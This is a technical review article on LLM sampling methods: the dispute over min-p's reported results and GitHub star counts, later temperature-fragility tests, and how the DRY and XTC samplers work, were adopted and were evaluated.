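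The sweep and the original GSM8K table are compatible. When temperature is tuned for the best score, the result is usually a low temperature, where the samplers barely differ. The sweep is therefore good evidence that min-p doesn't raise a model's best score. It doesn't show whether min-p helps someone who wants temperature 1.5 for other reasons, and it didn't measure diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the original data weakly suggest a benefit at high temperatures, though results there are worse overall than at normal ones.

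The critics also said the paper reported its creative-writing win rates unevenly. For temperature 1, it gave the higher of two results for min-p (52.0% instead of 50.1%) and the lower of two for top-p (50.1% instead of 50.4%). The later version corrects the top-p figure to 50.4%. Both the correction and min-p's reported advantage were tiny. Min-p was also tested with about twice as many settings as top-p and ten times as many as plain sampling, which gave it more chances of a lucky high score. The critics also objected that the paper compared every sampler with plain sampling instead of comparing min-p and top-p directly, because an AI judge that prefers A to B and B to C doesn't always prefer A to C.

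The reviewed paper stated that more than 54,000 GitHub repositories used min-p and that they had 1.1 million stars, the site's equivalent of bookmarks. Schaeffer and colleagues added up the stars of eight major language-model projects and got 453,000. The min-p authors explained that they had searched GitHub for the name of the sampler, which produced many false matches, and withdrew both numbers. One reviewer had already called the 54,000 repositories very impressive, and the area chair, who oversees the reviews, had quoted this when recommending the paper.

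In their place, the authors counted the stars of projects that offer min-p, first 350,000 across three projects and later 668,000 across twelve. The critics compared this to publishing a book and claiming credit for the whole library. The later version of the paper more carefully describes the figures as evidence of min-p's "availability and potential for impact". Nguyen and colleagues thank Schaeffer and Kazdan for constructive discussions but have kept their main conclusion, that min-p is better in both quality and diversity.

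### Later tests

Much of the disagreement is about temperature. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, September 2026) tested thirteen open-weight models at temperatures 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. The models answered 50 questions from GSM8K and 50 from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice exam with ten options, three times at each sampled setting. Ten of the models also ran with greedy decoding, plain sampling and six truncation set-ups, including min-p at 0.05 applied either before or after temperature. The prompts, length limits and grading stayed the same throughout.

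When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3 with plain sampling, six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, and the other seven lost at most 10. The six models lost points because they more often rambled until they hit the length limit or stopped without an answer, not because they gave more wrong answers. The size of the loss depended on training as well as the underlying model. Hermes-3, which another developer trained from the same base as Llama 3.1 8B, lost half as much as Llama did.

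Truncation helped where this collapse had begun. At temperature 1.3, every truncation sampler improved the fragile models' scores, and the best one for each model and task brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7. On six models that held steady, no sampler convincingly beat plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0. The largest gain was 3.3 points, although with so few questions a true gain of up to 9 points is possible. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception at ordinary temperatures. It had already lost 8 points on MMLU-Pro by temperature 1.0, and min-p raised its score by about 11 points.

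La Rosa also ran three models at temperatures up to 2.0. Top-p delayed the collapse in half of the cases, and min-p delayed it further. Top-nσ, which keeps tokens whose logits are within a set number of standard deviations of the highest logit, prevented it throughout that range.

These results explain how both sides could find support in the data. Nguyen and colleagues found large gains at temperatures that badly degraded the model's output, and Schaeffer and colleagues found none when they compared each sampler at its best temperature. However, the questions all had checkable answers, and the MMLU-Pro questions in the main test were all about business. The study didn't cover fiction, where a reader may want some of the variety that would count as error on an exam.

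A creative-writing test by Ding and colleagues supports min-p over top-p at high temperatures. When an AI judge compared Llama 3 8B's responses at temperature 3 with responses from greedy decoding, min-p won 51.6% of the comparisons and top-p won none. The group's own sampler, min-k, which cuts the list of tokens at a steep drop in the logits, won 53.6%. On GSM8K at the same temperature, min-k solved 76.0% of the problems, while min-p solved 28.8%. *Top-H Decoding* introduces a sampler that limits the overall uncertainty of the tokens it keeps, and reports improvements over min-p of up to 25.63% on creative-writing benchmarks. One of the min-p authors had already called top-nσ the best general-purpose sampler by far, in an online discussion after the ICLR talk.

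## DRY and XTC: two samplers against repetition and predictable prose

Min-p and the other truncation samplers remove unlikely tokens, but likely tokens cause two common faults in long stories. The model copies phrases from earlier in the text, and it uses stock wording where it could have written something else. In 2024 Weidmann designed DRY (Don't Repeat Yourself) to stop the copying and XTC (Exclude Top Choices) to make stock wording less common.

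### How DRY finds a copy

Suppose that a story contains the sentence "She heard the old clock on the wall", and that a page later the model has written "Later the old clock on the". If each word is one token, DRY works like this:

1. It takes the last token, "the", and finds every earlier place where that token occurs.
2. From each place it compares backwards, token by token, with the end of the story until the two differ. For the "the" that came before "wall", five tokens match ("the old clock on the"), and then "heard" differs from "Later". In the two places where "the" came before "old", only "the" itself matches.
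3. It looks at the token that came next in each place. "Wall" would continue a match of five tokens, and "old" a match of one. If a token could continue several matches, the longest one counts.
4. It lowers the logit of every token that would continue a match of at least the allowed length, usually 2. Here that is only "wall".

"Shelf", "mantelpiece" and all the other tokens keep their logits. With n for the match length and L for the allowed length, DRY subtracts

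multiplier × base^(n − L)

Weidmann's usual settings are a multiplier of 0.8, a base of 1.75 and an allowed length of 2. With these settings, the model can repeat any two tokens freely, and the penalty starts with the third. The last two columns below show what happens to a token that would otherwise have a probability of 90% or 99%.

| Match length | Penalty in logits | 90% becomes | 99% becomes |
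|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 80% | 98% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 69% | 96% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 44% | 90% |
| 5 | 4.3 | 11% | 58% |
| 6 | 7.5 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 10 | 70 | 0% | 0% |

The penalty has to grow quickly because a model in a loop often gives the next token a probability close to 100%. If every token of a copy had a probability of 99%, about 95% of two-token copies would grow to seven tokens without DRY, compared with about 2.5% with it. DRY subtracts from the logit instead of dividing it, so its effect doesn't depend on the logit's absolute size, unlike that of the ordinary repetition penalty.

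### Sequence breakers

Some text has to repeat, such as the speaker labels in a transcript. In a police interview, every question might follow a line break and "Detective Harris:". Once the model has written the colon, the last four tokens (the line break, the two words and the colon) match those before every earlier question. If those questions began with "Where", "What" and "Did", DRY would lower the logits of all three words by at least 2.5, and it would soon be penalizing every normal way to begin a question.

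Sequence breakers are tokens at which the backward comparison stops. text-generation-webui's DRY sets four by default: the line break, the colon, the quotation mark and the asterisk. With the colon as a breaker, the match after "Detective Harris:" has length zero, so DRY doesn't penalize any word that starts the next question. Longer names are only partly protected. When "Detective Chief Inspector Harris" is repeated, the first two words form a match of 2, so "Inspector" loses 0.8 logits and "Harris" 1.4.

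Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, tested the breakers on a 7-billion-parameter model writing tables and dialogue. DRY penalised a token that the format required at 28.4% of steps without breakers and 1.2% with them.

### An earlier phrase penalty and the spread of DRY

NovelAI had a similar method, called phrase repetition penalty, before DRY. According to NovelAI's help page *Advanced*, the first token of a recurring sentence appears as usual, the second gets a penalty, and the third gets a stronger one. Users choose from six settings, from "off" upwards, and don't see the numbers behind them. The *NAI Chatbotting Guide (WIP)*, dated 24 August 2023, suggests trying the light setting, so the feature is at least six months older than DRY. Weidmann's version was open code that people could add to the engines they ran at home, and they could adjust its numbers.

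He proposed it to text-generation-webui in March 2024. By 23 May oobabooga had merged it and asked for ideas to make it faster, since DRY has to search the earlier text at every step. In *DRY sampler performance optimization*, belladoreai (2024) offered some and called DRY a significant improvement in the fight against repetition. Speed is less of a concern now, since Weidmann and colleagues measured a slowdown in llama.cpp of only 2.6% with 128,000 tokens of text, less than the ordinary repetition penalty caused.

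*llama : add DRY sampler (#9702)* jointly credits two other volunteers, l3utterfly and pi6am, for the llama.cpp version. The change set the default multiplier to 0, so DRY does nothing until the user turns it on. ExLlamaV2 also adopted DRY. AlpinDale submitted an implementation to vLLM, but by 27 December 2024 it conflicted with newer code and needed reworking. In August 2026, Weidmann and colleagues listed the other engines as having adopted DRY, but for vLLM they still mentioned only requests to add it.

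### Tests of DRY

Weidmann is an author of the August 2026 papers on both DRY and XTC. Allen Roush, who also coauthored the min-p paper, designed and ran the experiments for both. Both papers therefore come from people with an interest in the results, although the DRY paper includes some figures that don't favour DRY.

In the main DRY experiment, three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters generated 16,566 responses of up to 256 tokens each to nine kinds of prompt, including chats, stories, tables and passages to copy. The main measure was the share of steps at which the model continued a copy of four or more tokens.

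| Method | Continues a copy of 4+ tokens | Continues a copy of 8+ tokens | Loop-free length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.4% | 6.9% | 100 |
| Placebo | 12.1% | 6.9% | 88 |
| Repetition penalty | 8.3% | 4.7% | 137 |
| DRY | 6.5% | 1.3% | 107 |
| No repeated n-grams | 4.3% | 0% | 102 |

The placebo altered randomly selected tokens as often as DRY altered matching ones. It had almost no effect, which is good evidence that DRY's effect comes from the matching. DRY reduced copies of four or more tokens by 47% and copies of eight or more by 81%, as one would expect from a penalty that rises so steeply. However, it barely lengthened the stretch of text before a loop, while the ordinary penalty extended it from 100 tokens to 137. The ordinary penalty makes every repeated token less likely, so fewer copies begin, whereas DRY cuts copies short after they have begun.

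These figures warrant caution. The main measure counts exactly what DRY penalises, and the team chose DRY's settings to minimise it. The ordinary penalty's row averages two settings, 1.10 and 1.20, instead of using the better one. The last row is also puzzling, because that method forbids any four-token sequence from occurring twice, so its rate in the first column should be zero.

The human study is more useful because it doesn't depend on that measure. Paid raters compared 600 pairs of responses from Qwen 2.5-7B, with three raters for each pair. They judged DRY better than no penalty at avoiding loops in 48% of comparisons and worse in 7%, and called the rest ties. They saw no clear difference between the two in fluency or formatting. Raters preferred DRY's formatting to that of a repetition penalty of 1.15 by 64% to 8%, and complained that the penalty had broken bulleted lists and got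 speakers' names wrong. But 1.15 is well above the 1.03 to 1.08 that Geechan recommends, and a milder penalty would probably have done less damage.

DRY also had little effect on Llama 3 70B's ability to solve maths problems. The model solved 92.0% of GSM8K problems with DRY, 92.1% without any penalty and 88.4% with the repetition penalty.

DRY's effect on text that should repeat is less clear. On prompts that called for refrains, names and recurring labels, it cut the rate of copying by about half. Weidmann and colleagues count this as a success because a ban on repeated sequences cut it further, but losing half its chorus still makes a song worse. Coding agents have the same problem because they must reproduce file names and lines of code exactly. In *Gemma4*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user running Gemma 4 in llama.cpp reports that it almost always gets stuck in looping thoughts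 when used with coding agents, but doesn't want to raise the repetition penalty for fear of worse output. DRY might stop those loops, but it could also corrupt code that the agent needs to copy.

The responses in the main experiment were also limited to 256 tokens, or a few paragraphs, whereas role-players' sessions can last for hours. And DRY only detects exact copies, so it misses the repetition if every chapter ends with the heroine gazing at the horizon in slightly different words.

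### How XTC works

p-e-w (2024), in *Exclude Top Choices (XTC)*, proposed a sampler for that kind of sameness on 18 August 2024. He pointed out that temperature and truncation never change the order of the tokens, so the most predictable word stays on top however they are set. XTC sometimes removes it. The user sets a threshold, usually 0.1, and a probability, usually 0.5. At each step, XTC finds all the tokens at or above the threshold. If there are fewer than two, it does nothing. Otherwise it acts with the set probability, removing all of these tokens except the least likely one and rescaling what remains.

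Suppose that three tokens have 50%, 25% and 12%, and that the remaining 13% is spread over a tail of unlikely ones.

| Token | Before XTC | When XTC acts | Average with probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | – | 25% |
| Second | 25% | – | 12.5% |
| Third | 12% | 48% | 30% |
| Tail | 13% | 52% | 32.5% |

When XTC acts, only 25% of the original probability is left, and more than half of that is in the tail, so XTC needs a truncation sampler before it. Min-p at 0.1 would set a cutoff of 5% here. If every token in the tail is below that, the third token is certain to be chosen whenever XTC acts. Weidmann recommended a looser min-p of 0.02, together with DRY.

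The rule keeps a token when it is the only sensible choice, such as "4" after "2 + 2 =". According to oobabooga, this was missing from his own earlier experiment, which always removed the top tokens.

Weidmann demonstrated XTC with a story about a wizard losing his magic, written by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. With min-p alone, the story took place in Eldoria, a name that language models use often. At temperature 1.5, the hero was Eldrion from Eldoria. With XTC, he was Gadryn from Eldrida. Weidmann considered the XTC version clearly the best and said that he had kept the first output from each setting. XTC can push the model from one plausible token to another, but "Eldrida" is still close to "Eldoria".

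### The argument over the threshold

LostRuins, the developer of KoboldCpp, asked whether a high temperature after strict truncation would have the same effect as XTC. Weidmann answered that strict truncation leaves only one or two candidates, while looser truncation at a high temperature makes poor candidates almost as likely as good ones. LostRuins also raised a harder case, in which one token has a probability of 85% and another 11%. XTC will force the second token whenever it acts, even though the first is far more likely.

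Another user, josephrocca, suggested a relative threshold like min-p's. Weidmann replied that after "shivers down her", "spine" might have a probability of 79% and "back" 12%. To remove "spine" and keep "back", a relative threshold could be no higher than about 15% of the top probability. But after "Behind the door there was a", the top token, "man", might have a probability of only 12%. The same threshold would fall to 1.8%, and XTC would remove "man", "woman" and nearly every other good word. In his view, a token with a 10% chance is a reasonable choice whatever the probabilities of the others.

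That is a good argument against a relative threshold, but the effect of an absolute one still depends on earlier truncation, because XTC runs after the probabilities have been rescaled. In the sword-fight example, "was" has 70.3% and "lasted" 9.5%, so XTC on its own does nothing. If min-p at 0.1 runs first, it keeps only these two words and raises "lasted" to 12%, which is enough for XTC to act. With XTC's probability set to 0.5, "lasted" then appears 56% of the time. A stricter min-p is meant to make the text safer, but here it lets XTC remove what was by far the most likely word.

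### Longer replies and dumber models

People immediately started testing XTC on GitHub and in an r/LocalLLaMA thread. KoboldCpp had it within three days. A month later, LostRuins wrote that hundreds of people were using it in KoboldCpp with great success, and one tester found a story from a 70-billion-parameter model beautiful. Others thought that XTC improved the writing but made the model "much dumber". One of them, using a 123-billion-parameter model, kept getting sentences like "He got out of the car and drove off." Weidmann suspected that Mistral models give several tokens similar probabilities, so that too many pass XTC's threshold, and he suggested raising the threshold.

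The most persistent complaint was that replies became too long. A model ends its reply with a special token, which XTC can remove. Suppose that at each natural stopping point this token has a probability of 80% and the start of another sentence has 20%. Without XTC, the reply runs past 0.25 stopping points on average. With XTC's probability set to 0.5, the chance of stopping falls to 40%, and the average rises to 1.5. The same thing happens to line breaks. One user, Ph0rk0z, watched a character's replies grow into 500-token blocks without a line break, gradually enough for the model to continue the pattern.

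Weidmann had seen nothing of the kind in several thousand messages from smaller models. He argued that every sampler affects length and that XTC can only select tokens that were already fairly likely. XTC does only select such tokens at each step, but long replies can still become much more common. Weidmann asked oobabooga to merge XTC without exempting any tokens. Oobabooga merged it on 28 September 2024 but exempted line breaks and the end token, saying that the sampler should make the words more creative and leave the format alone. Llama.cpp and ExLlamaV2 also adopted XTC.

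The later paper, *XTC* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026), is closer to oobabooga's position. Its algorithm includes an optional list of protected tokens, and the paper recommends protecting line breaks and the end token.

### Tests of XTC

The paper measures diversity mainly by the share of word pairs in a text that are distinct. XTC raised this share by 11% to 15% on four open-weight models with 12 to 70 billion parameters. Repeated three-word sequences became 27% to 47% less common. These gains came from strong settings, with XTC's probability at 0.75 or 1.0 instead of the usual 0.5.

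For the human study, Gemma 3 27B responded to each of 100 creative-writing prompts twice, once with plain sampling at temperature 1 and once with XTC at a threshold of 0.1 and a probability of 1.0. Three paid raters compared each pair without knowing which was which. They found the XTC version more creative in 62.3% of comparisons and the plain one in 21.0%. On general quality, they preferred XTC or rated the two equal in 84.4%.

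Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-4o, found less repetition but no clear change in overall quality. The differences in quality were −0.09 and +0.05 on a five-point scale, well within the margin of error. XTC seems to make stories fresher without making them better or worse overall, at least for short pieces.

The raters compared XTC only with plain sampling, so their verdict doesn't show that XTC is better than raising the temperature. The automatic tests also covered higher temperatures. On Gemma 3 27B, temperature 1.3 raised the share of distinct word pairs from 0.609 to 0.742, and one of the stronger XTC settings raised it to 0.770. Accuracy is the better argument for XTC. Llama 3.3 70B followed 81.2% of a set of checkable instructions with plain sampling and 79.5% with XTC at a probability of 0.5. A temperature of 1.15, which gave about the same diversity as XTC, reduced this to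 72.4%. XTC has no effect when only one token is likely, while temperature affects every step.

The experiments also tested stepfunction83's suggestion, from the GitHub discussion, to remove only the top one or two tokens. With a threshold of 0.1 and a probability of 1.0, Weidmann's rule increased the share of distinct word pairs from 0.307 to 0.494. Removing only the top token increased it to 0.434, about two-thirds of that gain. Weidmann and colleagues treat this as support for the original rule, but the comparison measured diversity and repetition, not whether the text still made sense. Someone who finds that XTC makes a model dumber might well prefer removing fewer tokens.

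XTC is a poor choice where the most likely token is the right one. In the paper's tests, code failed significantly more often when XTC's probability was set above 0.15, and extracting data into a fixed format got worse above 0.20. Both limits are well below the 0.5 that Weidmann recommends for fiction. The threshold may also need adjusting for each model.

The Antislop sampler, by Samuel Paech and colleagues including Roush, also aims to make prose less predictable. When an overused phrase appears, the sampler backtracks and has the model write something else. Weidmann and colleagues note in the DRY paper that such backtracking can avoid some of the damage that ordinary penalties do.
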